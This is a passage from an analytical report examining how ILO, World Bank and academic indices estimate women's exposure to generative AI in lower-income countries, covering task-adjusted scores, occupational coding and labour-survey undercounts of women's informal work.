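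If a country's data record only that someone is a sales worker, the method assumes that its sales workers are split among shops, stalls and street food in the same proportions as in the similar country whose data it borrows. The ILO–NASK index puts these three kinds of selling in different categories, so a poor match could change the result for traders considerably.

For the whole sample, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler estimate that about 32 per cent of employment is exposed in high-income countries and about 15 per cent in low-income ones. The ILO's model gives 34 and 11 per cent. Both studies use the same index, so the difference must come from the countries they cover and how they fill gaps in the employment data. The four-point difference in the low-income group matters more than it would in a rich country, because it makes the first estimate more than a third higher than the ILO's.

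The figures by sex come from a smaller sample of 49 countries, which covers 43 per cent of global employment and excludes China. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler count jobs in gradients 3 and 4 as at risk of automation. The table compares their results with those of the 2025 paper. The figure for men in high-income countries in the second row is calculated from the totals for both sexes.

| Share of employed people in gradients 3 and 4 | Women | Men |
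|---|---|---|
| World, Gmyrek and colleagues (2025) | 10.4% | 5.5% |
| High-income countries, same paper | 24.0% | about 12% |
| High-income countries, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler | 17% | 11% |
| Upper-middle-income countries, same paper | 10% | 6% |
| Low-income countries, same paper | under 3% | under 3% |

The two papers' estimates agree for men in rich countries but differ by seven percentage points for women there, which shows that an exposure share depends on the sample even where data are good. The uncertainty matters less for low-income countries because both estimates are very small, at 1.1 per cent of all workers in the earlier paper and less than 3 per cent of either sex in the later one. Most forecasts of AI job losses are about the kind of job that this small share of women hold.

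A World Bank publication of August 2026 shows a similar pattern but does not separate women from men. TechCentral.ie's *AI threatens jobs mainly in wealthy countries, World Bank report shows* (2026) reports that 14.2 per cent of jobs are at risk of automation in high-income countries, compared with 4.5 per cent in low- and middle-income countries. The second figure combines the poorest countries with much richer ones such as Brazil, so it is too high for the poorest.

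Gradients 1 and 2, which Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler associate with augmentation, show much smaller differences between women and men and vary less between rich and poor countries. On these estimates, women in a low-income country are roughly as likely as men to have a job that AI might assist, and neither group is likely to have one that AI might take over.

### Are women in lower-income countries more exposed than men?

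According to the World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*, women tend to be more exposed than men only in high-income and upper-middle-income countries, a different result from the ILO's 88 per cent. The finding comes from *The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, in which Demombynes, Langbein and Weber applied an exposure measure to labour force surveys from 25 countries with 3.5 billion people. Their measure covers AI in general, whereas the ILO's covers only generative AI.

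The two findings can both be true. The ILO counted countries, so a country where women lead by half a point counts the same as one where they lead by 15 points. The World Bank researchers compared income groups, and a few populous countries can dominate a group if the researchers count every worker equally. Women can also be more likely than men to work in the most exposed jobs and still be less exposed on average. For example, if 5 per cent of women and 2 per cent of men are clerks, women lead in gradient 4, but their average exposure may be lower if a much larger share of women than men work on farms.

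Exposure varies considerably among countries outside the richest group. The ILO's *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026) applies the 2025 index to the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Nearly 80 million workers there, or 22.9 per cent, are in exposed occupations, about three quarters of them in gradients 1 and 2. Gradient 4 includes 4.8 per cent of employed women and 2.3 per cent of employed men, almost the same as the world averages.

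National figures are much further apart. BusinessWorld reports that 5.85 per cent of women and 2.15 per cent of men in the Philippines are in gradient 4. The Philippines has long been a lower-middle-income country, yet the March 2026 brief found more than 40 per cent of women's employment there exposed, a level similar to Switzerland's. The ILO attributes the country's high overall exposure partly to its service economy and its large outsourcing industry, including call centres. Timor-Leste is at the other extreme, with only 0.3 per cent of workers of both sexes in gradient 4. Việt Nam News' *GenAI could transform millions of jobs in Việt Nam* (2026) reports that about one worker in five in Viet Nam is in an exposed job, and that women are more likely than men to be in one.

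The regional estimate is least reliable for the countries with the most informal work. The surveys for Laos (2017) and Myanmar (2020) predate many of the changes in phone use and trade that might matter for a market woman. The ILO also does not adjust for how many workers are online. Employment in the region's highly exposed occupations has kept growing, though in some of them it has grown more slowly among young people.

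Country income only roughly predicts women's exposure to AI. In a lower-middle-income country with many call centres and offices, women's exposure can be similar to that in a rich country. The poorest countries have so few office jobs that the gender gap in exposure can't be large.

### Offices, farms and market stalls

The ILO gives an occupation the same score in every country and for both sexes, so any gap between women and men in its estimates comes entirely from the occupations they work in. The gender gap in exposure is the share of employed women who work in exposed occupations minus the share of employed men who do. If 5 per cent of employed women and 1 per cent of employed men are secretaries, that occupation adds four percentage points to the gap. If 3 per cent of employed men and no women drive vans, which the index also counts as exposed, that occupation subtracts three.

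In rich countries, the sum is large because women hold most clerical jobs. The March 2026 brief lists typists, payroll clerks, secretaries and receptionists among the occupations most at risk. Some male-dominated occupations, notably software development, also have high scores, but men more often work in manual trades such as building and repair. HRD's *GenAI to hit women's jobs more than men's, ILO warns* quotes the brief's statement that women's higher exposure "is closely linked to entrenched occupational segregation". In other words, the norms, care duties and hiring practices that steer women into office support also determine their exposure.

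Under the brief's method, a country's share of exposed workers depends only on its mix of occupations, so fast adoption of AI or good internet cannot raise it. Yet the brief attributes the highest levels of women's exposure to the rapid spread of AI in the countries concerned, as well as to the large share of women in services. The ILO's announcement also mentions digital readiness as a reason why rich countries are more exposed than poor ones.

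In poorer countries, the occupations that produce the gender gap in exposure employ few people of either sex. According to People Matters, women there work mainly in agriculture and low-productivity services, and they have less access to formal jobs in health, education and public administration. Agriculture has minimal exposure at every income level, and the index counts cleaners, cooks and dressmakers as not exposed. Men's exposed jobs also narrow the gap, since vehicle drivers make up a large part of gradients 1 and 2 in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

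The low averages do not apply to every woman in these countries. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler find that 32.5 per cent of college graduates in low-income countries are in exposed occupations, close to the 37.7 per cent in high-income countries. They do not give this figure by sex, but a woman with a degree and an office job in Bamako has about the same exposure score as a similar woman in Paris, though far fewer women in Mali than in France have such a job. The researchers think losing clerical jobs would still matter in poor countries, because these jobs are a large share of the good jobs there and helped women enter paid work in today's rich countries.

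Commerce, meaning wholesale and retail trade, has the largest share of exposed employment in low-income countries, and its exposure is mostly in gradients 1 and 2. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler compared occupations with household income or spending in 16 countries, ten in Latin America and six in West Africa. Among occupations below the national median for household income or spending, the only exposed ones were in gradient 1, and they included sales workers, drivers, handicraft workers and some elementary occupations. In Senegal, 30 per cent of workers in the richest fifth of households were in exposed occupations, compared with 6 per cent in the poorest fifth.

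The ILO does not split its figures for commerce by sex, but it is fairly safe to infer that much of women's exposure comes from small trade. Fewer than 3 per cent of women in low-income countries are in the top two gradients, which contain the typical office jobs, so most of the women the ILO counts as exposed must be in gradients 1 and 2. Selling is the largest source of jobs in those two gradients and one of the main occupations of women in informal work. The share that comes from trade will vary by country, since women run most of the market stalls in some countries and men do in others.

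A typical exposed woman in a high-income country is an office worker, while in a low-income country she is more likely to be a trader or shop assistant. AI could do most of the office worker's tasks but only a few of the trader's or shop assistant's, yet both are counted in the claim that women are more exposed to AI than men. That claim may also lead readers to assume that the trader or shop assistant is at risk of losing a job, when she may well have no employer.

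The count of exposed women is also less stable in poor countries than in rich ones. Between 2023 and 2025, the ILO's estimate of employment in its most exposed category rose from 2.3 to 3.3 per cent of the world's workers. The share in the less exposed categories fell from 29.2 to 20.5 per cent, because the researchers revised the scores and redrew the categories. More than half of the 29.2 per cent was in a category they called "the big unknown". Nearly all exposure in low-income countries is in these lower categories, so such revisions affect their estimates most.

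A single occupation can account for much of a country's exposed employment. The ILO counts shop sales assistants as exposed, and they make up 6.7 per cent of employment in Poland and 5.1 per cent in Guinea-Bissau. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler estimate that 12 per cent of jobs in Mali, another West African country, are exposed. If the share in Guinea-Bissau is similar, shop assistants make up roughly two fifths of its exposed jobs.

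## Does the same job title mean the same tasks in a poorer country?

The ILO gives each occupation the same score in every country, and so assumes that people in that occupation do the same tasks everywhere. An accounts clerk in Accra has the same score as one in Warsaw, even if the clerk in Accra writes her entries in a paper ledger.

Tijdens and Visintin (2016), in *What do workers do?*, pointed out that ISCO, the international classification of occupations, assumes that a job title involves the same tasks in every country, and that nobody had tested this on a large scale. AI researchers adopted the assumption. Demombynes and colleagues, for example, applied one set of occupational scores to all 25 countries in their sample.

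There is reason to doubt that people with the same job title do the same tasks in richer and poorer countries. *The Skill Content of Occupations across Low and Middle Income Countries* (2016) used workers' own reports to measure the skills that occupations require in ten low- and middle-income countries. The skills were similar across developing countries but different from those in the United States, according to a chapter by Pieters, Kujundzic, Burger and Gondwe in *Cracking the future of work* (2021), a book from the Argentine think tank CIPPEC. *Global Divergence in the De-routinization of Jobs* (2022) compared 87 countries and found that workers in poorer countries do more routine work than people in the same occupation elsewhere, mainly because they have different technology.

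Two teams have since adjusted AI exposure scores for what workers in each country do. Both teams used the OECD's PIAAC survey and the World Bank's STEP survey. PIAAC asks adults, mostly in richer countries, how often they do various things at work. STEP asks similar questions in the towns and cities of low- and middle-income countries. The Global Automation Atlas also varies its estimates by country, but it changes how feasible automation is, not the task content.

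### An index made from workers' answers

In *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025) start from Felten's index, which rates how close AI comes to each of 52 abilities in O\*NET, from 0.88 for putting information in order to about 0.3 for physical strength. The PIAAC survey does not measure these abilities, so the researchers chose 18 survey questions as proxies, including how often a person uses email, fills in forms, works physically for a long period or faces problems that take half an hour's thought.

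For each ability, they ran a regression on the answers of American workers:

Y = β₁Q₁ + β₂Q₂ + … + βₙQₙ + error

Y is how much the worker's occupation needs the ability, according to O\*NET. The Qs are her answers, and the βs are the weights that best predict Y from them. The researchers kept the 35 abilities that mattered most for AI or that the questions predicted best, and used three to eight questions for each.

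The researchers could then score any worker in any country who had answered the questions. They use her answers to predict how much her job needs each of 35 abilities. They multiply each prediction by that ability's AI score, add up the results and divide by the number of abilities relevant to her occupation. Two people with the same job title can therefore have different scores. Across American occupations, the new scores correlate at 0.91 with Felten's originals, so the questions reproduce the American index well.

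That check does not show that the American weights hold elsewhere. For example, the regression predicts oral comprehension, the ability to understand what people say, from how often someone plans her own activities, gives presentations and uses email. With the American weights, a manager who does all three every day gets 0.55. A stallholder who plans her own day but never sends an email or gives a presentation gets 0.26, although she may listen to customers all day. STEP has no question on planning one's own activities, which leaves only presentations and email. None of the 18 questions is about customers or selling.

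The surveys cover 53 countries. For 55 more, Lewandowski and colleagues predicted the scores from national statistics such as income per head, urbanisation and internet use, with a separate model for each of eight broad occupational groups. The score for a saleswoman in Bangladesh is therefore not based on any Bangladeshi worker's answers. The 108 countries account for about 89 per cent of the world's employment.

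Average exposure in the least developed countries studied is about 0.5 standard deviations below the American average when every country is given Felten's American scores, and about 0.8 below when the scores are country-specific. The standard deviation here measures how much scores vary in the United States. Low- and lower-middle-income countries have 40.2 per cent of the workers in the global comparison, but 61.8 per cent of those in the least exposed quarter of jobs and 16.7 per cent of those in the most exposed quarter. The researchers conclude that earlier studies, including the ILO's first index, overestimated exposure in poorer countries. *Workers' Exposure to Artificial Intelligence Across Development Stages* (2026), a revised edition for the Asian Development Bank, reports the same main results.

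### Which workers' tasks differ?

Lewandowski and colleagues attribute most of the variation between countries to differences in tasks within occupations, which account for 78 per cent of the variance. The occupational mix accounts for 31 per cent and an overlap between the two for −9 per cent. These figures can easily mislead a reader interested in market traders, as a made-up example with two occupations shows.

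| | Share of workers, rich country | Score, rich country | Share of workers, poor country | Score, poor country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 40% | 1.0 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Sellers | 60% | 0.0 | 90% | −0.1 |
| Average score | | 0.40 | | −0.07 |

The two countries' average exposure scores differ by 0.47. If both countries had the rich country's scores for each occupation, the gap would be 0.30, which is the effect of the occupational mix. The usual decomposition measures the effect of tasks by giving the rich country's mix of workers the poor country's scores. That lowers the average by 0.38, so tasks appear to matter more than the mix. But the two effects add up to 0.68, which is 0.21 more than the actual gap, because scores differ a lot for professionals and the poor country has few of them. Weighted by the poor country's own workers, the task differences come to only 0.17, and a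 seller's score is just 0.1 lower than in the rich country.

The published figures follow a similar pattern. Replacing common scores with country-specific ones widens the gap for the least developed countries from 0.5 to 0.8, so task differences account for about 0.3, less than two fifths of the gap. The 78 per cent describes variation among all the surveyed countries, many of them rich countries with similar occupational mixes. That estimate is also unstable, since the first version of the study, *Workers' exposure to AI across development* (2025), gave about 47 per cent.

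The differences in tasks are largest among managers, professionals and technicians. The exposure of service and sales workers barely changes with national income except in the richest countries, notably in Scandinavia, where it rises sharply. Exposure in elementary occupations, which include cleaners and street vendors, has no consistent relationship with income. Craft workers, including dressmakers, are somewhat less exposed in poorer countries. Clerks have the highest exposure at every income level.

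Lewandowski and colleagues' correction therefore applies mainly to jobs that few women in informal work hold. It is good evidence that a manager in Accra is less exposed than a manager in Warsaw. For a market trader, it suggests little or no change, but it relies on questions that leave out most of what she does.

Lewandowski and colleagues also made no estimates for countries poorer than Kenya, the poorest one surveyed. Zambia and Guinea are the only two of the 20 low-income countries in the paper by Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler for which they have scores, and both scores are predictions. Most of the "low-income countries" in Lewandowski and colleagues' headline finding are lower-middle-income.

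### The ILO and World Bank adjustment

Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler tested the same assumption for the ILO–NASK index, using PIAAC data from 31 countries and STEP data from 15. The two surveys are hard to combine. PIAAC asks how often people do something, while most STEP questions allow only yes or no. Many STEP answers are also missing. On average, 38 per cent of answers to its reading questions are blank, and the share is 63 per cent in Ghana and 56 per cent in Sri Lanka (Caunedo, Keller and Shin, 2023, *Technology and the Task Content of Jobs across the Development Spectrum*).

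Caunedo and her co-authors found a way round this. Both surveys have identically worded questions about using a computer at work, and almost everyone answered them. The researchers therefore estimated from PIAAC how each kind of task goes with computer use, and used the result to fill in the tasks for STEP. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler applied the method to individual workers:

Task = α + β × Computer use + error

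They estimated α and β from PIAAC for seven kinds of task, such as reading and guiding others. For each STEP worker, they put her computer use into the equation and took the result as her task score. They then combined the seven scores into five broader measures, scaled so that American workers average zero. The table shows what goes into each measure in PIAAC and which measures the researchers used to adjust exposure.

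| Measure | PIAAC questions behind it | Used in the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytical | Reading at work; problems needing half an hour's thought | Yes |
| Non-routine interpersonal | Selling, persuading, negotiating, advising, teaching | Yes |
| Routine cognitive | Having little say over one's own activities and time | No |
| Routine manual | Working physically for a long period | Yes |
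| Non-routine manual | Skill or accuracy with hands or fingers | No |
| Computer use (asked directly) | Using a computer at work | Yes |

The adjustment itself is a second regression, for 46 countries and broad two-digit occupations:

Exposure = f₁(CU) + f₂(RM) + f₃(NRA) + f₄(NRI) + error

CU stands for computer use, RM for routine manual tasks, and NRA and NRI for non-routine analytical and interpersonal tasks. Each f is a smooth curve, so the relationship need not be a straight line. The ILO exposure score on the left is the same in every country, while the task measures on the right vary between countries. The model estimates which tasks usually go with a high score. If clerks in one country use computers less than clerks elsewhere, it predicts a lower exposure score for them. Averaging the predictions, weighted by employment, gives each country an adjusted score.

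Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fall markedly in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rise. The link between exposure and national income also becomes much stronger. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler conclude that standard indices probably overstate exposure in lower-income countries, as do Lewandowski and colleagues. Caunedo and her co-authors had found the same pattern in tasks before anyone applied it to AI. In their data, richer countries do more analytical work partly because they have more analysts, but more because people in the same occupation do more of it. This difference within occupations is greatest for managers, professionals and technicians.

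### How much of the adjustment is computer use?

For the STEP countries, the adjustment depends on computer use alone. Each task score is a constant plus a multiple of computer use, and so is the sum of the rescaled scores. The second regression has four inputs, but in a STEP country three of them are rescaled copies of the first. When Ghana's sales workers get a lower adjusted score than Poland's, the only information about the Ghanaian workers used in their score is how much they use computers.

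Suppose two women in Accra, a cloth trader and a house cleaner, never use a computer. The method gives them the same interpersonal score, although the trader spends her day persuading and negotiating, which PIAAC's interpersonal questions cover. It also gives them the same score for physical work, even though STEP included questions about it.

Caunedo and her co-authors found that their inferred scores correlate strongly with scores built directly from STEP answers, except for manual work. Their results changed little when they let the link between tasks and computer use vary with national income or between occupations. These checks make the method reasonable for comparing whole countries, but they give weaker support for applying it to traders. The correlation could be high just because professionals use computers and do analytical work while labourers do neither, even if sellers do a lot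 of interpersonal work without a computer.

For seven countries with detailed PIAAC data, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler could use direct answers about selling and persuading. Chile, the poorest of the seven, had more interpersonal work than most of the others at every level of exposure. One country is weak evidence, but a method that infers conversation from computer use could easily miss such a difference.

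Computer use is also a doubtful guide to exposure, which is about what AI could technically do. A clerk who keeps a paper ledger uses no computer, but an AI assistant could do much of her record-keeping from a photograph of the page. The same is true of the cloth trader's sums. A lower score for such women partly measures how little technology they have, which is closer to adoption than to exposure. Reducing the estimate again for poor internet access would count some of the same disadvantage twice.

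Lewandowski and colleagues' index depends less on answers about computer use because it also uses answers about forms, prices, physical work and problem-solving, but the frequency of email still enters the formula for most of its 35 abilities. When the researchers recalculated their scores using only the questions and answer scales available in STEP, the new ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.69 with the ranking from the fuller version. The agreement between the two teams is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because changing the questionnaire changed the ranking considerably and both teams relied on the same STEP interviews.

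These interviews took place between 2012 and 2016, before cheap smartphones had reached many market traders. A woman who now takes orders by voice note would probably have told the interviewer that she used no computer, and might say the same today. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler acknowledge that part of the gap between rich and poor countries reflects the age of the data, since computer use rose between survey rounds. Lewandowski and colleagues found that exposure rose over about a decade in all but one (Hungary) of the 13 high-income countries that PIAAC surveyed twice, mainly because tasks changed within occupations. Their predictions allow for the passage of time, but they have no repeat survey to show how fast tasks changed in lower-income countries other than China.

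### Which women do the surveys cover?

STEP interviewed people only in urban areas, so both teams left out skilled agricultural workers in every country, including subsistence farmers. The adjusted scores therefore don't cover rural workers such as village dressmakers and traders, or farming, which employs a large share of women in informal work. Leaving out farmers matters less than it seems, because subsistence farmers already score far too low on the ILO's index to count as exposed.

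The 46 countries include no low-income country, so the poorest group in Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler's comparison of tasks is lower-middle-income. They also calculate only country averages. The ILO's gradients depend on the spread of task scores as well as their mean, so the researchers did not reclassify any occupations. There is therefore no adjusted figure to replace their estimate that 15 per cent of jobs in low-income countries are exposed, and market traders are still in gradient 1 in every country.

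Reclassification would matter most for those traders, who are only just above the threshold. Lewandowski and colleagues' results for sales workers suggest a smaller fall in score than the ILO's country averages do, but the sales results cover all sellers, from supermarket cashiers to women at market stalls.

### Do women and men in the same occupation do the same tasks?

The adjustment by Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler gives one result per country, for both sexes and for formal and informal workers together. Worker-level data allow a finer comparison. Pieters and her co-authors, in the CIPPEC book, used STEP data from 13 places, counting China's Yunnan province as one. Their sample included self-employed and unpaid family workers. They calculated each person's routine task intensity:

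RTI = R − (A + M)

R measures routine work, such as repetitive tasks done with little autonomy. A measures abstract work, which combines thinking, learning, dealing with clients, giving presentations and supervising. M measures non-routine manual work, which here means driving and repairing things. The table shows averages for six lower-middle-income countries. Zero is roughly the average for all workers in each country, so the figures compare women with men, not one country with another.

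| Country | Abstract tasks, women | Abstract tasks, men | RTI, women | RTI, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | −0.25 | 0.32 | 0.37 | −0.47 |
| Laos | −0.14 | 0.15 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
| Bolivia | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.37 | −0.44 |
| Kenya | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.15 | −0.12 |
| Sri Lanka | −0.07 | 0.05 | 0.35 | −0.24 |
| Philippines | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Women's work was more routine-intensive than men's in all 13 places except the Philippines. Much of the difference comes from men's driving and repair work, which lowers their routine task intensity (RTI). Sewing does not count as manual work on this measure, so it does not lower a seamstress's RTI.

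Routine task intensity (RTI) was designed for older kinds of automation, so a high value does not mean high exposure to generative AI. Abstract tasks are more relevant because they include thinking problems through and presenting to clients, which a language model can help with. Women did fewer abstract tasks than men in most of the countries, and the gap in Ghana was 0.57 standard deviations. In Armenia, Georgia, Ukraine and the Philippines, women did slightly more.

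Pieters and her co-authors also asked whether women's work is more routine than men's because women and men work in different occupations. They measured the gap as the share of women with an RTI above the national median minus the share of men, and split it into a part due to occupational mix and a part due to differences within occupations. In ten of the 13 places, nearly all of the gap arose within occupations. Occupational mix explained a third to a half of it in Bolivia and Ghana, and almost all of it in Kenya, where many women are in sales, services and elementary jobs. The split uses only nine occupational groups, so a female stallholder and a male security guard can count as having the same occupation. But finer occupational categories, education and ethnicity also explained only a small part of the gap.

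Lewandowski and colleagues provide the closest equivalent for AI. Among workers of the same age, education, literacy and sector, women's exposure is 0.106 higher than men's, but among those also in the same two-digit occupation, it is 0.130 lower. Women are more often in exposed occupations, such as clerical work, but do less exposed tasks within them. An index with one score per occupation captures only the first of these effects. Adding the sizes of the two gaps suggests that such an index would show a gap of about 0.24, more than twice the gap in the workers' own scores. This estimate is rough because the two comparisons use different samples, mostly of workers in richer countries.

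This suggests that the ILO's estimates exaggerate how much more exposed women are than men. In a country like Ghana, with few female clerks and a wide gap in abstract tasks, women might even be less exposed than men on average. That would fit the World Bank finding that women are more exposed only in high-income and upper-middle-income countries.

None of these studies separates the tasks of formal and informal workers, and the closest evidence is about education. Saltiel (2020), also using STEP, found that education strongly predicts how much non-routine work people do within the same occupation in developing countries. Lewandowski and colleagues found that workers with secondary schooling score 0.18 higher than those with only primary schooling in the same occupation, and those with higher education 0.40 higher. Informal workers usually have less schooling than formal workers, so they are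 probably less exposed on average than formal workers with the same job title.

Self-employment could instead increase exposure to AI. A shop assistant serves customers, while an own-account trader also buys stock, sets prices, decides on credit and keeps any accounts. AI could help with some of these extra tasks, though a contributing family worker at the trader's stall may do none of them.

STEP could help settle the question, at least for towns, because it covers all three kinds of worker. Most of the women surveyed in Ghana probably worked informally, so the national averages already describe informal work to some extent. But the samples include only 1,171 working women in Ghana and 647 in Sri Lanka, and dividing them by both occupation and formality would leave only a handful in many groups.

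## What do occupational data leave out of women's informal work?

An estimate of AI exposure is the number of people in exposed occupations divided by the number of employed people. Both numbers come from labour force surveys. Even if every occupation had the right exposure score, the estimate would be wrong if the surveys missed working women or recorded them under the wrong occupation.

When a survey misses employed women, its estimate of the share in exposed jobs can be too high or too low, depending on what work those women do. Suppose a survey finds 1,000 employed women, 140 of them (14 per cent) in exposed jobs, and misses another 100. If more than 14 of the 100 have exposed jobs, the true share is above 14 per cent, and if fewer do, it is below.

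### One main job

In a typical labour force survey, an interviewer visits a sample of households and asks whether each adult did any work for pay or profit in the past week, even for one hour. The interviewer then asks what the job was, and the interviewer or a data clerk assigns it an occupation code. A woman who does several kinds of work gets the code of her main job, usually the one that took the most hours, and researchers normally attach an exposure score to that code alone.

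A woman who spends 25 hours a week on a maize farm and 15 hours selling cloth at a market counts as a farmer in the statistics, and so as not exposed, though the cloth may bring in most of her cash. Ignoring her second job makes the estimate too low. The opposite error occurs when a stallholder who farms at weekends counts as exposed for her whole working week. The first error is probably more common where many more women farm than trade.

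Recording only a woman's main activity can hide other work she does. *What did they say?* (Abraham, Anjum and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with couples in villages in the Indian states of Karnataka and Rajasthan in early 2020. Of the 1,134 wives in the analysis, 46 per cent gave housework as their main activity over the past year, yet 63 per cent had worked for at least an hour in the past week on a farm, in a business or for wages.

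Some sidelines hardly appear in official statistics. Ng'weno and Dahouei (2025), in *AI and Semi-Formal Work*, discuss mobile money agents, who take in and pay out cash for customers' phone-based accounts. About 28 million people had registered as agents in 2024, but only about 10 million were active in a given month. A cloth trader who also works as an agent would normally appear in the data only as a trader, although checking and recording transactions is closer to what AI can do than folding cloth.

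### Questions that miss unpaid family work

Many women who help on a relative's farm or stall do not think of it as a job, so a general survey question about work tends to miss them. Several teams have tested this by asking randomly chosen households different questions.

The best-known test took place in Tanzania, as part of the World Bank's *Survey of Household Welfare and Labour 2007-2008*. *Do Labor Statistics Depend on How and to Whom the Questions Are Asked?* (Bardasi, Beegle and colleagues, 2010) compared four versions of the survey, which used either a short or a detailed set of questions and asked people either about themselves or about another household member. The labour experiment covered 1,344 households in seven districts, according to *Are You Being Asked?* (Kilic, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2022).

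The short version of the survey opened with one question, whether the person had done any type of work in the last seven days, while the detailed version first asked about three groups of economic activity. The short version initially counted more workers because many people reported cooking and cleaning at home as work. After the researchers excluded domestic work, the share of women counted as employed was about five percentage points lower in the short version than in the detailed one, according to Abraham and colleagues' summary. Across the four versions, labour force participation varied by as much as 10 points.

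Abraham and colleagues ran a similar test in Karnataka. One group of households answered a single question about their activities in the past week. Another answered separate questions on self-employment, help on a family farm or business, wage work, apprenticeships and small-scale production, followed by a "recovery question" meant to catch work the earlier questions missed. The detailed questions raised women's employment rate by 10 percentage points and made no discernible difference to men's. Most of the added work was unpaid family work.

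In Sri Lanka, the ILO and the World Bank randomly assigned households to either a labour force survey or a living standards survey. *Measuring Women and Men's Work* (Discenza, Gaddis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the labour force survey found 22 per cent more employed women than the living standards survey, but only 3 per cent more men. The living standards survey had no recovery questions, which pick up work that people don't report at first. It missed people with casual jobs of a few hours, helpers in family farms and businesses, and others in informal work, most of them women. After the team revised the living standards survey's questions, the gap was 6 per cent for both sexes.

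Contreras, Dinarte-Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gaps*, tried a cheaper remedy with 1,008 households in El Salvador. They drew up a list of common local work from discussions with residents. Interviewers read the list to one group before the standard questions, only to jog people's memories. This took about three minutes per person.

| Place | Version that found fewer women | Version that found more women | Difference in women's employment rate (points) |
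|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | One general question | Separate questions on three groups of activity | about 5 |
| Karnataka, India | One question about the past week | Questions on five kinds of work, plus a recovery question | 10 |
| Karnataka, India | One question about the past week | The same question for each of the seven days | about 7 |
| Sri Lanka | Living standards survey | Labour force survey with recovery questions | 8.1 |
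| El Salvador | Standard labour questions | The same questions after a list of local activities | 6.8 |

More specific questions found more employed women in all four countries, and the additional work was mostly of a kind that people would overlook. The less specific questions therefore probably undercounted employed women. Over-reporting can also raise the count, as the Tanzanians who reported their housework show, and Abraham and colleagues had no independent record to check answers against.

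Most of this work is farming. Among the working wives in the Indian couples survey, 58.8 per cent described themselves as contributing family workers, and nearly all of these helped with farming. The ILO's index counts crop farming as not exposed to AI, so leaving these women out doesn't change the number of exposed women, but it shrinks the total and makes the exposed share too high. WEDGE, a research programme at the University of Maryland, similarly found that 28 per cent of women in the Delhi area were counted as working when asked about their status, compared with about 33 per cent when asked about specific activities and 44 per cent when these included caring for livestock.

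Because general questions miss few men, the error inflates women's exposed share but barely changes men's, which distorts the comparison between the sexes.

### When someone else answers

Interviewers often accept one person's answers for the whole household, because finding everyone at home takes several visits. In half of all labour force surveys, these proxies give 30 to 50 per cent of the answers, according to Contreras and colleagues.

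In the Indian villages, Abraham and colleagues asked husbands and wives separately about themselves and each other. By the wives' own reports, 69.5 per cent of them were in the labour force, compared with 63.8 per cent by their husbands' reports. Average weekly hours were similar, at 32.5 for the women who said they worked and 31.2 for those whose husbands said they did. Wives' reports about their husbands did not differ significantly from the husbands' own.

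Husbands also described the work differently. They reported 35 per cent of the women who called themselves self-employed as family helpers and 26 per cent as outside the labour force. Confusing owners with helpers doesn't change an exposure estimate, because both get the same score, but a self-employed woman whose husband reports that she doesn't work is left out of the estimate altogether.

This bias against women is not universal. In Tanzania, the journal version of the study (2011) found that proxy answers had no effect on women's employment rates but lowered men's substantially, mostly because proxies left out farm work. In El Salvador, when interviewers made up to five attempts to reach each person in one group, women's reported employment changed no more than men's.

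The evidence closest to market trade comes from Malawi, where the statistical office ran two national surveys at the same time in 2016–17, with the same questionnaire and field teams. In one, interviewers tried to speak to each adult privately. The other followed the usual practice, which allows proxies to answer for other household members. Kilic and colleagues found that the usual practice lowered the share of women recorded as running a business outside farming by 3.6 points. That is about 45 per cent of the rate in the ordinary survey, which implies that the ordinary survey found a rate of about 8 per cent and private interviews would have found nearly 12. The comparison was not a randomised experiment, and the surveys differed in more than who answered, so proxies may explain only part of the gap.

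Unlike the missing farm helpers, these missing women may be in exposed jobs, because many small businesses outside farming are in trade and the ILO counts stall traders and shopkeepers as exposed. If enough of the women run stalls or shops, leaving them out makes the estimated exposed share too low.

### Codes too broad to tell sellers apart

Even when a survey counts a trader, it must also give her the right occupation code, because the ILO assigns its AI exposure scores to four-digit ISCO-08 occupations. Gaddis, Oseni and colleagues (2022) observe in *Who Is Employed?* that published breakdowns rarely go below the first digit, and that interviewers and data entry staff often choose the finer categories at their own discretion.

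One-digit occupation codes group a woman who fries dough at the roadside with shopkeepers and supermarket supervisors, although the ILO–NASK index puts the three in different categories. They put a hawker of plastic goods in another group, with cleaners and labourers. If the hawker tells the interviewer that she runs her own business, a hurried coder might even classify her as a manager.

Where a country lacked detailed occupation codes, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler used a similar country's average scores. These scores are too high if the similar country has more shops and market stalls and too low if it has more street sellers, and the coarse data can't be used to tell which is the case.

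### Farming for the family's own use

Under the 1982 standards, a woman who grew maize counted as employed whether she sold it or her family ate it. In 2013 the 19th International Conference of Labour Statisticians limited employment to work for pay or profit. A woman who says her crop is mainly for her family to eat is now classed as doing "own-use production work", a separate category that also covers housework and childcare.

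The statisticians had good reasons to change the definition. The old one counted almost everyone in a farming village as employed, so the employment rate was a poor guide to the supply of paid work. It also counted growing food for the family as employment, but not cooking it. However, the change has a large effect on the number of people counted as employed in Africa, where Gaddis and colleagues found that 13 of 48 sub-Saharan countries switched to the new definition between 2016 and 2019. The table gives the percentage of farmers who said they produced only or mainly for sale, and who would therefore still count as employed because of their farming.

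| Country | Women, start of season | Women, end of season | Men, start of season | Men, end of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana (four districts) | 72 | 82 | 79 | 82 |
| Malawi (two districts) | 22 | 41 | 21 | 58 |
| Nigeria | 29 | 39 | 29 | 42 |

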